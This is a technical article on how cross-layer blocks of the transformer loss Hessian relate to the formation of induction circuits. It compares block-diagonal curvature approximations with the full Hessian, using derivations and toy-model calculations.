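# Cross-layer Hessian blocks and the formation of multi-layer circuits in transformers

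## Background: the induction circuit and the layer blocks of the Hessian

The transformer is the neural network design behind current language models. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower a loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms the trained weights implement. They call a small group of components that together do one identifiable job a circuit. Some circuits fit inside a single layer, while others combine weights from two. The best understood of the two-layer circuits is the induction circuit, which a model uses to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the same text.

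The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and it describes the curvature of the loss. Each entry measures how the slope of the loss along one weight changes as that weight or another one changes. Entries for two weights in the same layer lie in the diagonal blocks, and entries for weights in different layers lie in the cross-layer blocks. Most practical curvature methods compute the diagonal blocks and set everything else to zero. If a circuit works only through the joint action of two layers, the discarded entries may contain the signal of its formation.

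### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which successive layers then update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum of the initial vector and all layer outputs so far, at each token position, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding its result. A standard layer consists of attention followed by a small feed-forward network. Only attention moves information between positions, and much of the work on induction omits the feed-forward network.

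An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with four weight matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. At each position i, a head computes a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i from the stream vector x_i. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, where j is no later than i, gives a score, and a softmax over j converts these scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to the stream at position i. W_Q and W_K thus determine which positions the head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it moves.

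Since the stream is a plain sum, a later head can pick up what an earlier head added to it. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition, according to whether the earlier output enters through the later head's queries, keys or values. They measure its strength from the weights alone. For K-composition the measure is ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖), in which W_QK joins the later head's query and key matrices into one and W_OV does the same for the earlier head's output and value matrices. A head typically works in a tenth to a hundredth of the stream's dimensions, so two heads can easily use separate directions and ignore each other. In the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, most heads did just that, and the only marked composition was K-composition between a single first-layer head and several heads in the second layer. (A software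 bug distorted their original plot of these scores, and they attached a corrected one.)

### The induction circuit

That first-layer head was a previous-token head, and the second-layer heads were induction heads. When token A is followed by B in a text and A occurs again much later (A B … A), the model should predict B.

In the first layer, the previous-token head at B's position attends one step back, to A. Its value and output matrices copy the identity of A into the residual stream there, so the stream now holds the vector for B and a record that the previous token was A. The head does the same at every other position.

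In the second layer, the induction head at the second A forms a query from the token A. Its key matrix picks up the marks that the previous-token head left, so the key at B's position encodes A as well. Query and key match, the head attends to B, and its value and output matrices copy B into the prediction. The earlier head's output reaches the later head through its keys, which makes this K-composition. If the previous-token head puts all its attention one step back, the part of the score that produces the match is

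(W_Q e_A) · (W_K W_O′ W_V′ e_A),

where e_A is the vector for token A, W_Q and W_K belong to the induction head, and the primed matrices to the previous-token head. Weights from two layers multiply one another here, and if either factor in W_K W_O′ is zero, so is the match.

Tracing such a product through the weights is much more complicated in large models with feed-forward layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). They report signs of another route in GPT-2 that also needs two layers, in which the earlier head passes on a position instead of a token and the later head takes it in through its queries.

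A single layer of this kind is not enough for induction because its keys and queries depend only on the tokens where they are computed. The key at B's position encodes B and the query at the end encodes A, so the two positions share no information at the start, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer attention-only model can learn only a table of word pairs and "skip-trigrams", rules by which an earlier token and the present one together make some next token more likely. Even these rules are imprecise, because a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

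Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that if a one-layer transformer with h heads, m-dimensional vectors and p bits of precision solves the task exactly on inputs of n tokens, then h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows as log n. The proof uses a game in which Alice holds k bits and Bob wants one of them, whose index only he knows. For Bob always to succeed, Alice must send him at least k bits. The two write a joint sequence in which Alice's bits alternate with Bob's symbols, and Bob places a question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the end. A correct induction step at the last position returns that bit. A one-layer head's output there is a ratio of sums over positions, so Alice can condense her share of the sums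 into a message of roughly m·p bits per head. If h·m·p were much smaller than k, Bob could always succeed with fewer than k bits from Alice, which is impossible. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a similar gap for sequences drawn from Markov chains, where each token depends on the one before.

The theorem concerns growth, and it only weakly constrains networks of realistic size. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had twelve heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. Twelve times 768 is 9,216, which exceeds the context length even before counting bits, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer model solving the task. Their one-layer models nevertheless formed no induction heads. To find out what was missing, they added one trainable number per head that let it blend each token's key with the previous token's key. With these "smeared keys", a one-layer model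 acquired the ability, and a two-layer model acquired it earlier than an otherwise identical control. So a second layer ordinarily supplies keys that carry information about the preceding token.

### The loss, its curvature and saddle points

Write L for the training loss and θ for the list of all weights. The gradient g collects the first derivatives of L and points in the direction of steepest increase; gradient descent takes small steps the opposite way. The Hessian H has the entry ∂²L/∂θ_i∂θ_j for each pair of weights. For a small change d in the weights,

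L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

An eigenvector of H is a vector that H only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The loss curves upward along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and downward along one with a negative eigenvalue. A point where the gradient is zero and H has eigenvalues of both signs is a saddle, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, illustrate this with the function 5x² − y², whose Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 10 along x and −2 along y. Gradient descent that starts near the origin shrinks x and moves y away from zero. It escapes the saddle faster when the negative eigenvalue is larger in size and when y starts farther from zero. Close to a saddle with weak negative curvature, progress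 can stall for a long time on a plateau that looks like a minimum before the loss drops. Dauphin and colleagues argue that saddle points are a greater obstacle than poor local minima in networks with many weights. In small networks trained on image data, they found that more of the eigenvalues were negative at points of higher error, as predicted.

### Dividing the Hessian by layer

If we group a two-layer network's weights by layer into θ₁ and θ₂, the Hessian becomes a 2 by 2 array of blocks.

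| | Layer 1 weights | Layer 2 weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1 weights** | H₁₁: diagonal block, kept | H₁₂: cross-layer block, set to zero |
| **Layer 2 weights** | H₂₁: cross-layer block, set to zero | H₂₂: diagonal block, kept |

H₂₁ is the transpose of H₁₂, so the two hold the same numbers. For a change d₁ in the first layer and d₂ in the second, the curvature term expands to

dᵀHd = d₁ᵀH₁₁d₁ + d₂ᵀH₂₂d₂ + 2 d₁ᵀH₁₂d₂.

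A block-diagonal approximation drops the last term. It still gives the correct curvature for a change to only one layer, but it treats the effects of changing both layers at once as additive.

How much the block-diagonal approximation misses depends on the direction in which the loss falls. If x and y in 5x² − y² were weights from different layers, it would miss nothing, because the downward direction involves only y. It does worse on the loss ½(1 − ab)², where a is a weight in layer 1 and b is a weight in layer 2. In a simplified picture of the induction circuit, a is how strongly the previous-token head writes its output, and b is how strongly the induction head's key reads it. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero. Changing either weight alone leaves the loss at ½, but moving both by the same small amount s lowers it by about s². Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 0 there and the cross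 entry is −1, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and the point is a saddle. The block-diagonal approximation is the zero matrix, which has no curvature in any direction.

Real heads have other uses, so their diagonal blocks will not vanish like this. With positive diagonal entries p and q and a cross entry c, a direction of negative curvature exists exactly when c² exceeds pq. The approximation makes a saddle look like a minimum only in that case. Plain gradient descent doesn't compute the Hessian and would leave the saddle regardless. The error affects optimisers that rescale their steps by the approximate curvature, and researchers who use it to monitor training.

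In a network of L equal layers, the approximation keeps the L diagonal blocks out of L², so the share it keeps falls with depth as 1/L, from 1/2 for two layers to 1/12 for twelve and 1/40 for forty. This share counts entries and doesn't measure their size. Researchers accept the loss because the full Hessian is too large to be practical. The smallest of the full-scale models that Olsson and colleagues studied has 13 million weights outside its embeddings, so its Hessian would have about 170 trillion entries.

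The best-known method of this family is K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) to speed up training. It uses the Fisher matrix, an average of products of first derivatives. For the usual losses, this matrix equals the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, which is the curvature that remains when the network's output is treated as linear in its weights. The simpler version of K-FAC assumes that the derivatives of weights in different layers are uncorrelated, as *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) explains. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) also uses only one block per layer, and cites Martens and Grosse for the claim that the Hessian is in practice typically dominated by its diagonal blocks.

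Martens and Grosse claim only that the inverse of the Fisher matrix is approximately block-diagonal, or block-tridiagonal (with neighbouring layers included), and they report that the Fisher matrix itself lacks this structure. A matrix whose inverse links only neighbouring layers can still have nonzero blocks between all pairs of layers. *Block-diagonal Hessian-free Optimization for Training Neural Networks* (2017) offers only the hypothesis that interactions within a layer are more useful for training than interactions between layers. Even if this is right, a block's usefulness for an optimiser's next step does not determine what it reveals about a circuit. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, object that methods such as K-FAC do not capture interactions between layers at all.

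### The induction transition and the claim under test

Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly. They followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer attention-only models to a forty-layer model with 13 billion weights. They recorded each model's loss and measured how much it learns from context by the gap between its loss at the 500th token of a text and at the 50th. They also gave every head a prefix-matching score, the average share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head should pick. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the gap widened from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) and then stayed there. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The loss also fell visibly faster for a stretch, which produced a bump, the only place where the loss curve was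 not convex. In the small models the window came at 1 to 3 billion tokens. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Removing induction heads from the trained small attention-only models destroyed almost all of their in-context learning, which is strong evidence linking the two. For the large models, the evidence is only that the heads and the ability appear at about the same time, across about 15 snapshots per model. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that the window might be when a network learns to compose its layers in general, with induction heads as only one product. If so, a rise in cross-layer curvature at that moment would not by itself point to the induction circuit. The learning rate was also still ramping up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlapped with the start of the small models' window. It cannot be the whole cause, because the smeared-key models had the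 same schedule and their transition came at a different time.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) later studied the transition in a smaller setting in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the right answer is the label that followed A. Accuracy first plateaued at 50%, with the models splitting their predictions between the two labels in the sequence, and then the loss fell almost to zero as induction heads appeared. Singh and colleagues suggest that the plateau may mark a saddle, and they presume that neither the previous-token head nor the induction head lowers the loss on its own. They did not compute the Hessian; their main experiments clamp chosen activations during training to isolate the parts of the circuit. Their models also formed several induction heads, which drew on three previous-token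 heads in a many-to-many pattern, so the relevant curvature may not be confined to the Hessian block for a single pair of heads. In a still simpler model, Muşat and colleagues found that three parameters, one in each of its three weight matrices, are enough to produce the drop in loss.

Two claims connect this history with the Hessian. The first is that curvature estimates built only from diagonal blocks can miss the formation of a circuit that spans layers. The two-weight example proves that this is possible, but not that real networks behave similarly. The second is that the cross-layer blocks joining the circuit's layers grow when the circuit forms, either in absolute size or relative to the diagonal blocks. This does not follow from the first claim, and only measurement can settle it. In the two-weight example, the cross entry is already −1 before either weight has moved, so a block-diagonal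 method would miss a cross-layer block that was large from the start.

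## What a cross-layer block contains

Taking the second derivative in two steps shows where the −1 cross entry in the two-weight example comes from. The same steps work for any two layers of any network.

### The Gauss-Newton part and the residual part

Let f be the vector of a network's outputs for one training example. In a language model, the outputs are the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Let r be the vector of first derivatives of that example's loss with respect to f, and let S be the matrix of second derivatives. For the squared loss ½‖f − y‖², with target y, r is the error f − y and S is the identity matrix. For a language model's cross-entropy loss, r is the vector p of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and S is diag(p) − ppᵀ.

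The Jacobian J_i holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights θ_i of layer i, one row per output. By the chain rule, the gradient for layer i is J_iᵀr. Now let the weights of layer j move. The vector r changes because the outputs change, at the rate S J_j. The Jacobian J_i may change as well, because the effect of layer i on the outputs can depend on what layer j does. The product rule adds the two contributions:

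H_ij = J_iᵀ S J_j + Σ_c r_c ∂²f_c/∂θ_i∂θ_j,

where c runs over the outputs. Averaging over the training examples gives the block for the whole loss. The product J_iᵀSJ_j is the Gauss-Newton part and the sum over c is the residual part. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, write the same formula for any two weight matrices. They call the parts the outer-product Hessian and the functional Hessian, names they take from Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*.

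For small weight changes d_i and d_j, the Gauss-Newton part contributes (J_i d_i)ᵀ S (J_j d_j), which is large when the two changes would separately move the outputs in the same way. The residual part takes the output movement that the two changes produce together, beyond the sum of what each produces alone, and multiplies it by r. It is negative when that extra movement lowers the loss.

If two heads in different layers both raise the logit of the same token, and neither reads what the other writes, the logits are a sum of one function of θ_i and another of θ_j (ignoring the normalisation that most transformers apply before the output). The mixed second derivatives of the logits are then zero, and so is the residual part of the block. The Gauss-Newton part is generally not zero, because both heads affect the same logit, so a large cross-layer block does not prove that the heads compose.

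In the two-weight example, the output is ab, the target is 1, r = ab − 1 and S = 1. The Jacobian is b for weight a and a for weight b. The cross entry is the sum of the Gauss-Newton part, ab, and the residual part, ab − 1. At a = b = 0 the cross entry is −1, all from the residual part. At ab = 1 the residual part is zero and the Gauss-Newton part is 1.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by n weight matrices with no nonlinearities between them, so f = W_n … W_1 x. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but its loss depends on products of weights, as a transformer's does. If every matrix except W_k stays fixed, the output is linear in W_k and its second derivative with respect to W_k is zero, so the residual part of every diagonal block is exactly zero. The output is bilinear in any two different matrices, and its mixed derivative can be nonzero, so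 the residual part lies entirely in the cross-layer blocks.

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann derived every block for the squared loss. Their formulas amount to the following, where Δ_k and Δ_l are small changes to two matrices, layer k comes before layer l, and E is the average over the data.

Gauss-Newton part: E[(W_n…W_{k+1} Δ_k W_{k−1}…W_1 x) · (W_n…W_{l+1} Δ_l W_{l−1}…W_1 x)]

Residual part: E[(f − y) · (W_n…W_{l+1} Δ_l W_{l−1}…W_{k+1} Δ_k W_{k−1}…W_1 x)]

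The Gauss-Newton part contains one pass through the network for each change. The residual part contains a single pass with both changes and takes its inner product with the error. This part depends on the data only through the matrix Ω = E[(f − y)xᵀ], which measures how the errors correlate with the inputs.

With two layers, the residual part is E[(f − y) · Δ₂Δ₁x]. It depends on the weights only through the error, so small weights do not weaken it, even when both matrices are zero. With three layers, every residual block contains the remaining weight matrix, and the entire Hessian vanishes at zero weights. The coupling between two layers can thus depend on a third component already passing on a signal, as it does in the induction circuit.

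The residual part also accounts for many of the directions in which the Hessian acts. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann proved formulas for the rank (the number of independent directions) of each part. For a network with 64 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and 10 outputs, which has 7,400 weights, the formulas give a rank of 640 for the Gauss-Newton part and 2,000 for the residual part. Each extra hidden unit adds 20 to the rank of the residual part and nothing to that of the Gauss-Newton part. The formulas matched the ranks of full Hessians, which the researchers computed in 64-bit precision on images shrunk to 64 pixels. However, a direction with tiny curvature adds as much to the rank as one with large curvature.

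They also observe that the residual part behaves like a block-diagonal matrix after a suitable change of basis. This does not justify dropping the cross-layer blocks, because the change of basis must mix layers. One that kept the layers separate would leave the diagonal blocks at zero.

Piecewise-linear activations preserve the pattern away from their kinks. One example is the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Dangel, Harmeling and Hennig (2020) note in *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* that, in networks with these activations, the diagonal blocks of the Hessian and of its Gauss-Newton part are equal.

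Attention does not follow this pattern. Ormaniec and colleagues derived the Hessian of a single self-attention layer under the squared loss. In it, the block for the query matrix has a residual part because the softmax is nonlinear in the queries, while the block for the value matrix has none because the output is linear in the values. The query, key and value matrices also multiply one another within the layer, which gives further residual terms. If the whole layer counts as one unit, all of these terms fall inside its diagonal block. A transformer's Hessian therefore has residual terms both within and between layers, so their presence alone does not identify a two-layer circuit.

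### The mixed derivative for K-composition

In a two-layer attention-only model without normalisation, x_i is the stream vector at position i before the first layer, and z_i is the stream vector that enters the second. The earlier head attends from position j to each position m with weight α′_jm, so it reads the weighted average u_j = Σ_m α′_jm x_m. It then adds W_OV′ u_j to the stream at position j, where W_OV′ = W_O′W_V′. For a perfect previous-token head, u_j = x_{j−1}.

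The later head's attention score from i to j is s_ij = z_iᵀ W_QK z_j, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. K-composition contributes the term z_iᵀ W_QK W_OV′ u_j, which produces the induction match.

Write γ_ij for the derivative of the loss with respect to the score s_ij. The matrix W_QK affects the loss only through the scores, so a small change ΔW_QK changes the loss at the rate Σ_ij γ_ij z_iᵀ ΔW_QK z_j. A change ΔW_OV′ in the earlier head then alters this rate through the key-side vector z_j, the query-side vector z_i and the score gradient γ_ij. The key side gives the K-composition term,

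Σ_ij γ_ij z_iᵀ ΔW_QK ΔW_OV′ u_j.

The factor γ_ij is how much the loss would rise if the later head attended slightly more from i to j. The vector z_i describes the current token, and u_j is what the earlier head has read at j. The product ΔW_QK ΔW_OV′ is the new connection formed when the earlier head's update writes in a direction that the later head's update reads. The query side gives a corresponding term for Q-composition, with W_OV′ acting on u_i. The change in γ_ij contains the whole Gauss-Newton part and the curvature of the later head's softmax.

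The K-composition term belongs to the residual part, and it can vanish in several ways. One is that no gradient reaches the score. Let h_ij be the rate at which the loss would change if the later head took in more of what position j offers, and let h̄_i be the average of h_ij under the head's current attention weights α_ij. Differentiating the softmax gives

γ_ij = α_ij (h_ij − h̄_i).

This is zero if the head puts no attention on j, or if what the head would receive from j equals what it already receives on average. It is zero everywhere if the later head's own output-value matrix is zero, because h_ij is then zero throughout. This matrix corresponds to the third layer in the deep linear network, so the induction head must already move some token information to the output before attending to the right place can reduce the loss.

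The term also vanishes when the earlier head supplies nothing useful. If the head puts no weight on the token before j, u_j carries no trace of that token. Even a strong head contributes nothing if u_j is the same at every position j, as when the head always attends to the first token of the text, because the score gradients γ_ij sum to zero over j and a constant u_j cancels.

Finally, the contributions of different examples can cancel. The K-composition term equals the trace of ΔW_QK ΔW_OV′ T, where T is the average over the data of Σ_ij γ_ij u_j z_iᵀ. T plays the role that Ωᵀ plays in a two-layer linear network. It is large only if attending to j tends to lower the loss when the token before j matches the current token, as happens in text with repeated passages.

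Training adjusts the four separate matrices and not the products W_QK and W_OV′. Multiplying out gives a coupling for each pair:

| Pair of matrices | Joint change in the score | Other weights it contains |
|---|---|---|
| W_K and W_O′ | (W_Q z_i) · (ΔW_K ΔW_O′ W_V′ u_j) | W_Q, W_V′ |
| W_K and W_V′ | (W_Q z_i) · (ΔW_K W_O′ ΔW_V′ u_j) | W_Q, W_O′ |
| W_Q and W_O′ | (ΔW_Q z_i) · (W_K ΔW_O′ W_V′ u_j) | W_K, W_V′ |
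| W_Q and W_V′ | (ΔW_Q z_i) · (W_K W_O′ ΔW_V′ u_j) | W_K, W_O′ |

The coupling between W_K and W_O′ does not contain the product W_K W_O′, so it can be strong even while the later head ignores what the earlier head writes. The coupling between W_Q and W_V′ does contain that product, so it depends on the later head already reading the earlier head's output. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which is based on the norm of W_QK W_OV′, also stays near zero until then. Of the four couplings, the one between W_K and W_O′ is therefore the most natural place to look for a signal that precedes the circuit. The difference is one of degree, because all four matrices are nonzero in a randomly initialised model.

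The earlier head's query and key matrices also couple to the later head, because they determine u_j. This coupling contains the slope of the earlier head's softmax and the matrix W_OV′ as factors, so it is zero if the earlier head writes nothing or attends entirely to one position.

### A recursion over the computation graph

Writing out each block by hand becomes unmanageable in deeper networks. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh organise the calculation on the network's computation graph, in which each node is an operation and each edge carries one operation's output to another. For nodes v and w, they define the activation block H_vw as the second derivative of the loss with respect to small additions to the outputs of v and w. The calculation starts at the network's output and runs backwards:

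H_vw = Σ_u D_uvᵀ H_uw + Σ_u Σ_p Σ_i δ_u,i T_u,i(v, p) R_pw.

Here u runs over the nodes that take v's output as an input, and D_uv is the Jacobian of u with respect to that input. The sum over D_uvᵀH_uw carries back curvature from later in the network. The other sum adds the curvature that arises at u itself, where p runs over all the inputs of u, δ_u is the loss gradient at u, T_u,i(v, p) holds the second derivatives of u's i-th output with respect to its inputs from v and p, and R_pw is the response of p's output to an addition at w. This added curvature is zero whenever u is jointly linear in its inputs.

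Dangel and colleagues had earlier given the special case for a single module, the unit from which they build networks. They multiply the Hessian at the module's output by the module's Jacobian on both sides, then add the module's own second derivatives, weighted by the gradient. Passing the result backwards gives the exact diagonal block for each module's weights, but not the derivatives that couple the weights of two modules.

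Activation blocks alone do not determine the weight blocks. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh give the example of f₁ = ax and f₂ = bf₁, with f₂ as the loss. The loss is linear in the activations, so every activation block is zero, yet the mixed derivative with respect to a and b is x. This derivative comes from an additional term, which arises because b multiplies an activation that depends on a. The K-composition term has the same origin, since W_QK multiplies a stream vector that contains the earlier head's output. A researcher who records only activation curvature would miss this term. The conversion to weights must also sum the contributions from every place the network uses the same weight, which for an attention head means every position in the text.

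In a plain chain, each node feeds only the next, so the recursion reduces to transport. The block between an earlier node v and a later node w is JᵀH_ww, where J is the product of the Jacobians from v to w. If each Jacobian has norm at most ρ < 1, the norm of the block for nodes d steps apart is at most ρᵈ times the norm of H_ww.

For general graphs, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh prove a bound on the Gauss-Newton part of the activation blocks. Let s be the largest number of nodes that any one node feeds, and let ρ bound the norm of every edge's Jacobian. If sρ < 1, then

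‖Gauss-Newton part of H_vw‖ ≤ C (sρ)ᵈ,

where d is the shortest distance between v and w in the graph, and C is the norm of the second derivatives of the loss at the output. The proof applies the transport step repeatedly. Each step costs a factor of at most sρ and brings the two nodes at most one edge closer.

The bound assumes a single loss at the end of the graph and holds for one example at a time. It limits a block's absolute size, not its size relative to the diagonal blocks, so distant layers could still be strongly coupled in relative terms if the diagonal blocks are small too. It covers the full activation blocks only if every operation is locally linear in its inputs, which softmax attention is not. It does not cover the weight blocks, and Bolshim and Kugaevskikh state that it therefore does not justify the block-diagonal approximation in K-FAC. Blocks can also shrink with distance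 when the bound's condition on Jacobian norms fails. In their own fully connected networks, the norms were about 2.6 at initialisation, yet the blocks still shrank with distance.

**Skip connections.** A transformer's residual stream can never meet the condition if the graph shows each skip connection as a separate edge. The skip edge copies the stream unchanged, so its Jacobian has norm 1. The node it leaves also feeds the layer that the edge bypasses, so s and sρ are both at least 2. For a module that computes x + y(x), the rule of Dangel and colleagues gives the transported curvature as (I + D)ᵀ H (I + D), where D is the Jacobian of y and H is the Hessian at the module's output. The expanded product includes H itself, so curvature from later layers reaches earlier ones even when D is small.

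Bolshim and Kugaevskikh turn this into a bound for the block between the start of a chain of such modules and the network's output. If there are N modules and the Jacobian of each branch y has norm at most β, with β below 1, the block's norm lies between (1 − β)ᴺ and (1 + β)ᴺ times C. For twelve modules and β = 0.1, that is between 0.28 and 3.1 times C. In a plain chain of twelve steps with ρ = 0.5, the norm is at most 0.0002 times C. The lower bound does not extend to blocks between two arbitrary intermediate layers. A skip connection adds paths, but their contributions can cancel, so the block is not necessarily larger.

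In the graph of an attention head, the output node takes the queries, keys and values as inputs. The mixed derivative of the output with respect to queries and keys has two contributions, one from the curvature of the softmax and one from the multiplication of queries by keys. Ormaniec and colleagues find the same two contributions in their block for the query and key matrices. These contributions can offset each other. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh stress that the graph shows only where curvature can arise, and that its size has to be measured. In their small attention model, the Gauss-Newton part made up less than 2% of the query-key block.

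In the corrected version of their paper, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh withdraw their original claim to a new general calculus for Hessians on graphs. They now credit the exact Hessian of a multilayer network to Bishop (1992), recursions over graphs of vector-valued nodes to Martens, Sutskever and Swersky (2012), and expansions over weighted paths to Gower and Mello (2012). They also trace the split into Gauss-Newton and residual parts to earlier work, and say they are no longer developing the paper. The recursion is still correct, because it follows from the ordinary second-order chain rule.

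### What Gauss-Newton methods omit, and what a better fit removes

Dropping the cross-layer blocks and dropping the residual part are separate simplifications, and a method can make either without the other.

| | Diagonal blocks only | All blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Gauss-Newton part only** | K-FAC in its simpler version | Full Gauss-Newton matrix |
| **Gauss-Newton and residual parts** | Exact diagonal blocks of Dangel and colleagues | Full Hessian |

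A method that uses the full Gauss-Newton matrix keeps every cross-layer block but still omits the K-composition term. It also cannot detect a saddle, because squared loss and cross-entropy loss are convex in the outputs, so the matrix never has a negative eigenvalue. Any downward curvature in the loss must come from the residual part. At a = b = 0 in the two-weight example, the block-diagonal approximation of the Hessian is zero, and so is the full Gauss-Newton matrix, even with its cross-layer blocks included. Optimisation methods leave out the residual part by design. As Dangel and colleagues point out, the Hessian's diagonal blocks may have negative eigenvalues or no inverse, which makes them unsuitable for computing a step directly.

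Normalised coupling is the norm of a cross-layer block divided by the geometric mean of the norms of the two corresponding diagonal blocks. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its normalised coupling cannot exceed 1. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh prove this for activation blocks, and the same argument covers weight blocks. If the ratio exceeds 1 in the full Hessian, the residual part must be contributing and some direction must have negative curvature, but a ratio below 1 does not rule out either.

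The residual part also fades as training succeeds. In a deep linear network it is proportional to Ω, and Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann note that when Ω goes to zero the Hessian reduces to its Gauss-Newton part. They report the same behaviour in a small ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. At the best linear fit, Ω is zero even if errors remain, because the errors no longer correlate with the inputs.

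The same reasoning applies to language models, whose errors never vanish because the next token is rarely certain. If the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies in every context, r averages to zero in each context, and so does the residual part. The residual part measured on a finite sample of text will still be nonzero, because r does not average to exactly zero over a few tokens.

Before an induction circuit forms, the model's systematic errors on repeated text keep the K-composition term nonzero. Once the circuit predicts the repeated tokens correctly, this term shrinks, while the Gauss-Newton coupling between the two heads can persist and grow. The two parts may also have opposite signs and partly cancel. In the two-weight example, their sum is 2ab − 1, which is zero at ab = ½, so as ab increases, the size of the cross entry falls and then recovers.

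## Exact calculations in reduced models of a transition

In a model with two or three parameters, every entry of the Hessian has a formula, so we can follow the coupling between layers exactly, from the plateau to the final fit, and compare it with what a block-diagonal approximation retains.

### Two weights

In the two-weight example, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and its Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and cross entry 2ab − 1. If the weights start small and equal, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of very small steps) keeps them equal while ab rises from near 0 to 1. The table gives the Hessian along that path, with the normalised coupling in the last column.

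| ab | Loss | Each diagonal entry | Cross entry | Eigenvalue along a = b | Eigenvalue along a = −b | Normalised coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | undefined |
| 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The block-diagonal approximation misses the saddle at a = b = 0 and remains misleading after the weights leave it. The determinant of the full Hessian is (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), so the loss curves downward in some direction until ab reaches 1/3, even if a and b differ. The approximation keeps only the diagonal entries, which are squares, so it makes the loss look convex everywhere. At the minimum a = b = 1, it gives a curvature of 1 in every direction. The true curvature is 2 in the direction where both weights increase equally. It is 0 in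 the direction where one increases and the other decreases by the same amount, because a small step that way leaves their product almost unchanged.

The cross entry also controls how abruptly the loss drops. Under gradient flow a loss falls at the rate ‖g‖², and this rate changes at −2gᵀHg. The fall can therefore speed up only while the curvature along the gradient is negative. With equal weights this lasts until ab = 1/3, where the loss falls fastest. The diagonal entries only slow the fall, so all of the acceleration comes from the cross entry. Yet the cross entry shrinks in magnitude from 1 to 1/3 over the same stretch, as the two weights begin to work together, and it reaches zero soon after.

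### Three factors

Singh and colleagues motivate their clamping experiments with a product of three vectors, each standing for one part of the induction circuit. With one number per vector and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The cross entry for a and b is now 2abc² − c. As in the three-layer linear network, the entire Hessian is zero at the origin, so there it contains no more information than its diagonal blocks. The loss still falls if all three weights rise together by a small amount w, but only by about w³. The coupling has moved to the third derivative ∂³L/∂a∂b∂c, which equals −1. (Singh and colleagues describe the cross entries of the two-factor Hessian as positive. For a positive target they are negative, as in the table, but the saddle does not depend on the sign.)

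Escape from a third-order saddle is much slower. If every weight starts at 0.01, gradient flow takes about 4 time units to bring two factors to 0.5 and about 98 to bring three there. For three equal factors of size w, each cross entry is 2w⁴ − w, which is 0 at w = 0, −0.375 at w = 0.5, 0 again at w³ = ½ and 1 at w = 1. So with three factors, the absolute size of the coupling grows as the model leaves the saddle, while the normalised coupling, |2 − 1/w³|, falls from 998 at w = 0.1 to 6 at w = 0.5.

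Holding c at 1 gives the two-weight model again, with its shorter plateau. Holding both b and c at 1 makes the loss decay exponentially. Singh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their two-layer transformer. They kept one second-layer head and replaced chosen computations with perfect versions throughout training. Making one first-layer head attend perfectly to the previous token barely changed the transition. Replacing everything the first layer supplies with a perfect version shortened the transition to just over a third of its length but did not remove it. When only the copying step remained to be learned, the loss fell smoothly.

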